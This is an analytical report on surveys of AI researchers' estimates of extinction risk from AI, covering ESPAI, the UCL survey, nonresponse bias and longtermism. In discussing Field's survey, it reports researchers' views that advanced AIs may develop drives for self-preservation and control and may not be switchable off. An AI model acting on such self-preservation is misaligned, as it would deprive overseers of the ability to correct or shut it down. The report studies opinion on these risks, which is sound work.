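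This difference helps reconcile the UCL result with ESPAI's. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to worry about it, but can still give a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome on ESPAI's five-outcome question, which tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Doubt about AGI is only part of the explanation, though, because the great majority of those who considered it inevitable also named some other worry.

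They were also more likely than other respondents to want AI developed as quickly as possible. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the open answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a majority who consider AGI inevitable, unless many of them have a modest idea of AGI, which the survey did not define.

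According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 87 percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9 percent thought that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, the corresponding shares of the British public were 57 and 28 percent. Researchers nevertheless think it more important for society to debate the risks of AI than the benefits, according to the team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

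The 87 percent result is consistent with a median risk of 5 percent, since many ESPAI respondents who were optimistic overall still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

### A probability and a top worry

A researcher who builds speech-recognition systems might tell ESPAI's organizers that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, but answer "voice fraud" when the UCL team asks for the one thing that most worries her. Both answers can be sincere. She thinks extinction or disempowerment is a real danger but will probably never happen, while she has already seen criminals use cloned voices to cheat elderly people and is certain that this will get worse.

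The median estimate of extinction risk doesn't determine the share of researchers who name extinction as their top worry, or vice versa. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5 percent chance and ranked it second among their worries, the median would be 5 percent and the top-worry share would be zero, because a question about the top worry doesn't count second choices, however close they are to the first. If three of them gave extinction a 90 percent chance and ranked it first, while the other 97 gave it no chance, the top-worry share would be 3 percent and the median would be zero.

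The speech researcher's answers are harder to reconcile if "most worries you" means "does the most harm on average". A 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone means 400 million expected deaths, and no plausible amount of voice fraud would do comparable harm. Even if extinction made up only a tenth of her 5 percent and disempowerment the rest, there would be 40 million expected deaths.

She may not worry in proportion to expected harm. Most people don't, and they tend to worry about things that are close, visible and within their power to change. She may also not fully believe her own 5 percent. It could be a way of writing "unlikely but not impossible", as it seems to have been for many of the college graduates who gave much lower estimates when they answered in odds. The UCL result weakly supports this second reading, because people who believed in a 5 percent chance of dying with everyone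 they know might mention it more often.

The two results also matter differently for setting priorities. A policymaker can combine a probability with judgments about how bad the outcome would be, how far more work would reduce the risk and what else the money could do, without sharing the respondents' worries. If volcanologists put the chance of an eruption at 5 percent, a nearby town should plan an evacuation, even if all the volcanologists worry more about other things.

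The top-worry share is better evidence about researchers' own concerns, and it counts against the claim that ESPAI shows researchers treat extinction as the main problem with AI. The finding that 70 percent want more safety research doesn't support that claim, since ESPAI's definition of safety research covers many smaller dangers. The top-worry share also doesn't show what researchers think society should fund. Someone could worry most about misinformation but want the next research grant to go to alignment because they think plenty of people are already working on misinformation.

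### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues think the way ESPAI frames its questions undermines the value of its findings. They argue that its organizers treat researchers as having privileged access to the future by asking them for forecasts. Asking for the probability of extinction also leaves respondents no room to describe the risk in other terms, they say, and the resulting figures hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They add that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

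Their objection draws on earlier work in the sociology of technology, which suggests that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people slightly further from it. If that holds for AI, a survey should record researchers' doubts instead of combining their guesses into one figure. The UCL team therefore asked researchers about their own field and its responsibilities, and let them describe their worries in their own words.

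Some critics also think such questions do harm. Tim van Erven, the machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in ESPAI, told Scientific American that vague ideas about extinction serve as "a smokescreen" that distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

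In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace defends the probabilities on the ground that policymakers have to guess anyway. Grace argues that where no reliable model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace also considers the UCL survey weaker in most respects, partly because its response rate was lower and the paper reports no effort to reduce nonresponse bias.

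The criticism that ESPAI hides disagreement is only partly fair. The headline median of 5 percent hides it, but Grace and colleagues also publish the spread of answers, and the question about eleven scenarios let respondents express concern about much besides extinction. UCL's open question has a different limitation, because naming one worry doesn't tell us how likely a person thinks any other danger is. If every respondent believed that AI had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone but worried more about their children's jobs, the answers would not show it.

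For that reason, the UCL data can't fully support O'Donovan and colleagues' recommendation that policymakers and researchers work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Few researchers named existential risk first, which shows that extinction is more prominent in public debate about AI than in researchers' answers when they choose the subject themselves. But it isn't evidence that the risk is small or that studying it is wasted effort.

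The two teams agree on that last point more than their criticism of each other suggests. In the same FAQ, Grace says that AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues than about human extinction. Some ESPAI respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace thinks this suggests that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probabilities they gave.

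### Other surveys of AI experts

Two surveys from 2025 also found researchers who combine optimism with serious concern. In the larger one, as O'Donovan and colleagues describe it, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, found through published articles, and compared them with members of the public. Bao's team used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers.

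| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, a view about twice as common among scientists as among the public. This fits the mixed expectations in ESPAI and makes it unlikely that they result only from asking people to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. A single question about the balance of risks and benefits can hide this ambivalence, because a scientist who considers the risks high could still be among the 87 percent in the UCL survey who thought that the benefits outweigh or balance them.

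The Pew Research Center compared the views of the American public with those of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. Fear of deepfakes could lead people to want regulation or safety research just as easily as fear of extinction could.

Both surveys support the general pattern of hope mixed with worry, but these findings don't show where extinction ranks. The evidence on that comes mainly from ESPAI's eleven scenarios, from October 2023, and the UCL team's open question, from summer 2024. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and researchers who answered "misinformation" in 2024 might answer differently now.

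## Who does not answer, and how much that could change the results

About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts could reach in 2023 did not take its survey, and the UCL team's findings do not include about 96 percent of the people it invited. If the missing researchers worry less about AI than those who answered, the field's median estimate of extinction risk could be below 5 percent, and the share who want more safety research could be below 70 percent.

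### Refusing a survey and skipping a question

Some researchers never take the survey (unit nonresponse). Others take it but skip a question or leave before reaching it (item nonresponse). When an ESPAI question has few answers, it is nearly always because the survey randomly assigned it to only some respondents, not because many skipped it.

Grace and colleagues report that in their 2023 survey, on average, 96 percent of the people who saw an opinion question answered it. For the most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, 90 percent did. Respondents had to answer the five-outcome question to continue. Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 2,650 (95 percent) finished the survey.

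In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace works out the most that skipping could have changed the median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question. If the 5 percent of respondents who left the survey early were the least worried of all, and another 5 percent, again the least worried, skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. That answer is 5 percent, the same as the reported median.

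Dropout is a bigger problem in the 2022 wave, where only 536 of 738 respondents (73 percent) finished. The five-outcome question drew 559 answers, and 48 percent of those gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10 percent or more. If all 179 of the other respondents would have given a chance below 10 percent, the share would have been 36 percent. That assumption is extreme, but a milder version could explain part of the apparent fall in concern from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023.

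Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and extinction first comes up on the third. Grace thinks many of them had probably left by then. If all 492 had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, the share giving at least 5 percent would drop from 58 to 49 percent. The share wanting more safety research would drop from 70 to 59 percent if all 492 were against it.

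### How different the nonrespondents would have to be

Refusal matters much more than skipping because so many people refused. In 2023, 15 percent of those contacted responded, and 58 percent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. These respondents make up 8.7 percent of everyone contacted (0.15 × 58). For a majority of everyone contacted to hold the same view, the rest must come from the 85 percent who did not respond. If x is the percentage of nonrespondents who hold it, then

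0.15 × 58 + 0.85x = 50, so x = (50 − 8.7) / 0.85 ≈ 49

The same calculation for the 70 percent who want more safety research gives

0.15 × 70 + 0.85y = 50, so y = (50 − 10.5) / 0.85 ≈ 46

The two requirements are close together because nonrespondents count for so much in both. The finding on safety research has more room for error because it starts from a higher figure. A majority would still support safety research if nonrespondents were about 23 points less favorable to it than respondents. On the risk of an extremely bad outcome, a gap of more than 9 points would remove the majority and pull the median below 5 percent.

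If we assume nothing about the people who did not respond, the survey shows only that between 9 and 94 percent of those contacted would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Any more precise estimate depends on how similar nonrespondents are to respondents.

Another way to measure the possible bias is to calculate how much more often worried researchers would have had to respond than the others. If exactly half of those contacted gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, then 17.4 percent of that half must have responded, compared with 12.6 percent of the other half, a ratio of about 1.4. The same calculation for the finding on safety research gives response rates of 21 and 9 percent, a ratio of about 2.3. The table shows what the true shares would be at various ratios.

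| Researchers with this view were | Gave at least 5% | Gave at least 10% | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| as likely to respond as others | 58% | 38% | 70% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% | 61% |
| twice as likely | 41% | 23% | 54% |
| three times as likely | 32% | 17% | 44% |

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, readers argued about which row is realistic. One, lilly, thought that many AI researchers were unconcerned about the risks and so had probably ignored the survey. Two computer science professors had described the mood in their field to lilly, and one said the survey didn't match it.

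Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a threefold difference in response rates would roughly halve the share who gave 10 percent or more. But he said even a twofold difference would surprise him, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. He expected differences by opinion to be no larger, and they could go in either direction.

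Even a ratio of 1.5, which Christiano considers ordinary, would reduce the 58 percent majority to 48 percent. It would then be wrong to write "most AI researchers", but the change would matter much less to someone deciding whether the danger deserves attention, because nearly half the field would still see at least a 1 in 20 chance of something like extinction. A majority would still support more safety research even at a ratio of 2.

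### An audience that came for the subject

People's opinions can affect who responds to a survey much more when they know the subject in advance. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. About 180 people chose to attend, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the talk.

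Before Soares spoke, his audience's median answer to the adapted ESPAI question on extinction or disempowerment was near 50 percent, about ten times the researchers' 5 percent. Only eight respondents were faculty or academic researchers, 13 were retired, and about half worked outside academia. Those who knew the subject well started with much the same estimates as newcomers, so the high median did not come only from enthusiasts.

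Changes in the question's wording explain part of that gap. Another question allows a cleaner comparison because other groups had seen it in exactly the same words. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 agreed, compared with 70 percent of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

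If selection alone explained the result, people who agreed would have to be about 6 times as likely as others to turn up and answer, starting from the voters' 70 percent, or 20 times as likely, starting from the undergraduates' 40 percent. The true ratio was probably lower, because opinion may have shifted as AI advanced and because the audience was older than the students. But both figures are far above the ratio of 1.4 that would eliminate ESPAI's majority, so a survey of AI researchers that advertised its interest in extinction could produce very misleading results.

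ESPAI did not advertise AI risk as a subject, and its results do not suggest that respondents took part because of an interest in it. In 2023, 42 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, and more than half attributed other people's concerns about AI largely or entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Some recipients may still have guessed the subject from the names of the organizers. In 2022, Grace tried sending invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with no logo. Each version got a response rate of 8 to 9 percent before reminders. Grace points out that this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the email varied too. Similar response rates also don't show that the same kinds of people responded to each version. A MIRI logo could attract some worried researchers and put off an equal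 number of skeptics, which would bias the answers without changing the response rate.

### What is known about the people who did not respond

After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, the year they started a doctorate, and whether they worked in industry or at a university.

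The biggest difference was in where people worked. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Grace and colleagues say most groups responded at similar rates, which somewhat understates these differences, but they also checked whether the differences could affect the results.

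For the most part, differences in who responded could not have changed the results much. Industry and university respondents gave the same median for extremely bad outcomes, and highly cited authors answered much like everyone else. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median on the extinction-or-disempowerment question, so more responses from that group would, if anything, have raised the estimate.

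Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but only about one in ten of the researchers were women, which limits the effect on the results. If women made up 10 percent of the nonrespondents and no woman gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 percent chance, correcting for the missing women would lower the overall share of researchers who did from 58 to about 56 percent.

Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's summary, wanted the organizers to make such corrections formally, by giving more weight to answers from groups with lower response rates. He expected the effect to be small, and the figures above are consistent with that. But weighting works only for characteristics the organizers can look up. A university web page lists a researcher's employer and publications but seldom their opinion about extinction. An engineer at Google who deleted the invitation may think quite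 differently from one who accepted it, and counting the second engineer's answer twice would not reveal the difference.

A few people have explained why they refused. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the earlier expert surveys in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) includes a reply from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI: "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." Müller and Bostrom worried that others who shared this view had not responded, so they picked 28 nonrespondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI sooner than the average respondent in their group. This was the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom had feared, but three answers are too few to draw a conclusion from, and the most determined skeptics were presumably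 among the 25 who still did not answer.

For the 2024 ESPAI wave, AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them wanted to prevent harm they expected from research like this. One mentioned advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other mentioned that long-term risks take attention away from "systemic problems".

Two out of 12 is a tiny basis for an estimate, but its implications can be calculated. Suppose one in six nonrespondents in 2023 refused for such reasons and would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, and the rest resembled the respondents. The share giving those outcomes at least a 5 percent chance would fall from 58 to about 50 percent. If none of these objectors wanted more safety research, support for it would fall from 70 to 60 percent. Grace doubts that even 10 percent of nonrespondents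 refuse for reasons of opinion. At 10 percent, the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance would be 53 percent.

### Answers by amount of prior thought

People drawn into the survey by concern about AI would probably have already spent time thinking about it. ESPAI respondents report how much thought they have given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (for people with a particular interest).

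In 2023, 10.3 percent chose "a great deal". Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on existential risk from AI. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance and were excluded, 53 percent of the remaining respondents would still have given that answer (47.5 divided by 89.7), and the median would still be 5 percent or more. So an influx of committed safety researchers cannot alone explain the headline result.

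The answers from respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" are even better evidence. Their median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 5 percent, compared with 9 percent among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". Someone who has barely considered a subject is unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of it, and is also unlikely to have recognized the organizers.

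This check would miss people like Dreyfus and Dietterich, who have thought about the subject but don't take part because they reject the way such surveys approach it. It also relies on the respondents with the least considered opinions. Christiano thinks this lack of thought complicates the results much more than nonresponse does. He believes typical machine-learning researchers have not considered the effects of AI very seriously, but their first reaction is to find a range of bad outcomes plausible.

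One table in the appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows a far larger difference between the two groups, but its figures conflict with other results from the survey. In that table, 71 percent of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of the 621 who had thought little about it. That is about 1,000 people in total. But only 38 percent of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave 10 percent or more. That would leave at most about 30 such people among the 970 or so who had thought a moderate amount about the subject, which is hardly believable. Another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes among those who had thought a lot, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10.

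The cause is probably a copying error. In the same column, the table lists 41 percent as the share of the high-thought group who gave extremely *good* outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Swapping the 41 and the 71 would remove the contradictions. About 41 percent of the high-thought group and 34 percent of the low-thought group would then have given extremely bad outcomes that high a chance, leaving a believable 37 percent for the people in between.

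The medians are therefore safer to cite than the 71 percent. Anyone who needs the exact shares can calculate them from the anonymized data with Tom Adamczewski's open-source code, which *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced.

### Critics of the sample and the funding

Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that he liked some of them but thought they focused on how much people should worry, when a careful analysis of each risk would be more useful. His opinion clearly affected his participation, and a vague invitation can't prevent that once a person has seen the questions. AI Impacts' best reply is that such cases seem rare. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

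Tim van Erven disliked the questions and regretted taking part in the survey, but he answered it, so his opinion is not missing from the results.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the 2023 venue list because it left out FAccT and AIES, which Mitchell calls the top venues for AI and ethics. A higher response rate would not fix this gap, because it concerns who was invited. For estimates about machine-learning researchers in general, the effect is likely to be small because the invitation list was so long. If 1,000 ethics researchers were added to the 20,000 people on the list, and all of them put the chance of extinction-level outcomes below 5 percent, the share putting it at 5 percent or more would fall from 58 percent to about 55 percent. The omission matters more for claims about everyone with relevant knowledge of AI's dangers.

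Mitchell received an invitation but ignored it, because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey therefore attracted junior people who get less email and people eager to be heard. The organizers found that highly cited authors were less likely to respond, which supports the first part of her guess. But those who did respond gave nearly the same answers about extremely bad outcomes as other respondents. The second part is harder to test, though only a small share of respondents had a particular interest in the subject, which counts against it.

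Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism who also pay for campaigns on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies these campaigns, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk.

Grace replied to the magazine that her colleagues' beliefs about AI vary more than people assume, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The FAQ adds that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of that money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and Grace thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on this and then introduce bias on purpose.

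The organizers registered their 2023 survey and analysis plan in advance and published the data, so outsiders can check the calculations. That addresses deliberate distortion, but a more plausible worry is that funders can influence the evidence without anyone behaving dishonestly, because they decide which surveys exist. A foundation worried about discrimination might have paid for a survey with four questions about biased hiring software and one about extinction. This influence would affect which subjects researchers are asked about, but it wouldn't explain why half of them answer 5 percent or more when asked about extinction.

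### Response rates on one basis

Grace defends ESPAI partly by comparing its 15 percent response rate with 4 percent for the UCL survey, though O'Donovan and colleagues report UCL's rate as 7.6 percent. All three figures are correct, but they are calculated differently. ESPAI's 15 percent is the share of people with working addresses who answered at least one question. Of the people emailed for the UCL survey, 7.6 percent started it, and the team analyzed answers from 4 percent. The table gives every rate as a percentage of emails sent.

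| Stage | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's response rate was 2.1 to 3.2 times UCL's, depending on the stage, which is less than the ratio of 15 to 4. ESPAI also paid $50, while UCL paid nothing. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that respondents to surveys like theirs are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly.

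Other surveys of AI specialists have also had low response rates. The survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* went to 1,090 people, and 10 percent responded. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a rate of 8 percent for Bao's survey of AI scientists. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys of all kinds, in which the median rate was 26 percent but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent.

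Lilly was not persuaded by such comparisons. Some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 percent, and a survey that pays its respondents well should get a higher response rate than average. No large survey of AI researchers comes close to 60 percent.

A low response rate makes bias possible but does not prove it. The error in a percentage equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap between respondents and nonrespondents. A survey with a 60 percent response rate and a 40-point gap is off by 16 points, while one with a 15 percent response rate and a 5-point gap is off by about 4. The response rate is easy to publish, but the gap, which matters just as much, is usually unknown.

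### Paying fewer people more

Lilly proposed that AI Impacts instead choose about 4,000 researchers at random and offer each $100. If 30 percent accepted, this would cost $120,000, slightly less than the roughly $139,000 needed to pay all 2,778 respondents $50 each. Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried offering $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

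If the response rate rose from 15 to 30 percent and 58 percent of respondents still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, about 47 percent of nonrespondents would have to agree for this to be the majority view among everyone surveyed, only slightly less than the 49 percent needed now. The higher response rate would be more useful for comparing people who respond easily with those who need more persuasion. If the share fell from 58 to 50 percent as the response rate doubled, only 42 percent of the additional respondents would have given that answer, and the share among people who still refused might well be lower. If it stayed at 58 percent, there would be much less reason to suspect that the remaining nonrespondents hold different views.

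Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias, and the AI Impacts FAQ now lists paying some people much more than $50 as something the organizers could still do. They may also be able to test for this bias using answers they already have. If the $50 offer in the 2023 pilot brought in people with little interest in AI risk, the early respondents in the paid group should have been less worried than those in the unpaid group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not report this comparison, or one between people who answered the first email and people who answered only after several reminders.

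## Whether the respondents are longtermists

ESPAI does not measure whether its respondents are longtermists. Commentators who say that most machine-learning researchers are not longtermists rely on indirect evidence. They are probably right that most would not call themselves longtermists, but the evidence is much less informative about how many hold similar views without having a name for them.

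### What the questionnaires cover

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the full first-wave questionnaire, which has no questions about moral views, future generations, effective altruism or longtermism. Most of the questionnaire concerns forecasts, the causes of past progress in AI and the value of safety research. The background questions cover how much thought respondents have given to HLMI and its social impacts, whether they are AI researchers, what they work on, and whether they work in industry or academia.

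A few questions come close to asking whether respondents are longtermists. The five-outcome question asks how HLMI will affect humanity "in the long run", but a respondent can predict the long run without caring much about it. The safety research question asks what society should prioritize, which is a value judgment, but it doesn't ask for reasons. About a tenth of the people who answered it also saw an optional box asking which considerations had been important to them. A respondent who wanted safety research for the sake of people in the far future could have said so there, but only 167 people answered the safety research question in 2016, so only about 17 saw the box.

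AI Impacts has changed the questionnaire only slightly since then, and none of the new questions in its published results for 2023 is about moral views.

### Prior thought and the preferred speed of progress

In 2023, only 10.3 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues report that 7.6 percent had given that much thought to when HLMI will arrive.

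These low shares suggest that few respondents are longtermists. Longtermists have written a great deal about AI, so a machine-learning researcher who adopted their view would probably take a particular interest in the subject. If every longtermist in the sample had such an interest, at most about a tenth of the sample were longtermists.

That limit depends on the strong assumption that every longtermist chose the top answer. A longtermist who works on image compression and worries mainly about pandemics might have chosen the next option down, "a lot", which the survey illustrates with "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". About two fifths of respondents chose one of these two answers, so a more cautious upper limit is about 40 percent. The answers don't set a lower limit, because a person can think about AI for years out of concern for jobs or civil liberties.

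Respondents' views on the speed of AI progress are also indirect evidence about their values. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work helped to found longtermism, calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying humanity's spread into space by more than ten million years. Someone who accepts this reasoning should be willing to accept a delay of a few years in AI progress for a small gain in safety. But 65 percent of those who answered the 2023 question on speed preferred the current pace or a faster one.

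This result suggests that few respondents reason as Bostrom does, but there are other explanations. A longtermist might consider the risk negligible or doubt that extra time would make AI any safer.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looked more closely at what AI experts believe. Severin Field ran its survey during a fellowship at ERA:AI, an AI safety program in Cambridge, England. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. The list also included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship. To qualify, a person needed a published paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job.

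About 10 percent responded, or 111 people. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. These percentages are consistent with 86 people having given their occupation, so only about eight worked on safety, most of them from Field's own program.

Participants rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, then said whether they agreed with nine statements. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

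| Statement, slightly shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
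| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Each participant then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. The texts ranged from Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem to a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. The readings changed opinions little, if at all.

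Field described two clusters of beliefs that tended to go together. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people think AI will have no goals of its own, that they can switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. They also tend to want AGI sooner. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expect advanced AI to try to preserve itself and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters come from correlations between answers, so an individual can hold some beliefs from each.

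Both clusters are about what AI will be like, so either could include longtermists as well as people who care only about those alive today.

Seventy-seven percent of participants agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. These opinions are compatible. An engineer may think the public worries too much about bridges collapsing and still expect bridge designers to worry about it. The 77 percent did not have to give a reason for their answer, and a catastrophe can be far less severe than extinction.

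Only the statement about the welfare of AIs is explicitly moral. Like longtermism, it concerns whose welfare matters, but a person can care about the suffering of machines without giving much weight to people born in 500 years. Field found that answers to this statement had little connection with the other beliefs, so at least one moral view is almost no guide to how worried a researcher is.

The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about comes closest to testing concern for the distant future. Longtermists don't consider a danger less important just because it is far in the future, so the fact that 42 percent agreed is some evidence that many researchers are not longtermists. But a longtermist might agree because they think work done today would be useless by the time AGI arrived, and someone with no interest in future generations might disagree because they expect AGI in five years.

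### Unfamiliar terms

Many of the participants knew little about the ideas of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Among academics the share was 70 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

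Whether a researcher knows the term "instrumental convergence" is weak evidence about their moral values, because the term refers to a prediction about how machines will behave. A researcher can understand it in detail without caring about the distant future. Writers on AI risk use the term often, so not knowing it suggests that a researcher hasn't read much of their work and is less likely to have picked up longtermism from it. But that researcher may have come to care about the distant future in other ways.

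People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Forty-three percent of participants had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimization", the standard term for training a model to minimize its average error on a set of examples, though many of them presumably do this at work. Fifty-one percent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, which is a very similar prediction. At least 14 percent therefore accepted something very like instrumental convergence while knowing at most its name. The same could easily be true of longtermism, a word that few people outside philosophy and effective altruism have reason to know.

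Familiarity with the terms does not even predict opinions about risk well. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. That link may partly reflect the few safety researchers in the sample, who tended to know the terms and to be worried. Concern may also lead people to read about safety and so learn the terms.

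### Reasons that researchers give

In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presented them with standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and asked what they thought. Field later transcribed 42 of the interviews and used Anthropic's language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments. Field turned the nine most common into the statements in the table.

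The table is therefore also a rough summary of what came up most often in those interviews. Researchers talked about how far away AGI is, whether AI will have its own goals and whether people could switch it off. None of the nine statements is that future generations matter less than people alive now. That would have been an obvious objection for anyone who rejected longtermism and thought the case for worrying about AI depended on it.

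The respondents may still have cared about future generations. They were responding to arguments about how AI might escape human control, which a person can accept or reject without having any view about people not yet born. Field also reduced 42 conversations to nine statements, which would have left out less common reasons. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical reading material on the subject to philosophical material. This may mean that moral philosophy had little influence on their opinions, or it may only reflect what they like to read.

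Participants in Field's survey could describe, in their own words, the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One wrote that the most pressing danger is corporations using AI unethically, rather than AI destroying humanity. Another worried about harms that build up slowly, such as fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that make war more likely. A third thought the biggest risk is that people rule out a catastrophe as impossible. None of the published answers mentions future generations, but they are only a selection, and the question was about other people's mistakes.

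### Groups closer to longtermism

People who work on existential risk often give much higher estimates than machine-learning researchers do. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations. Forty-four replied. In a separate survey in 2020, 75 researchers answered, some of them from the same organizations.

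| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 leaders, 2026 | extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Bensinger's 44 respondents, 2021 | the future is drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% |
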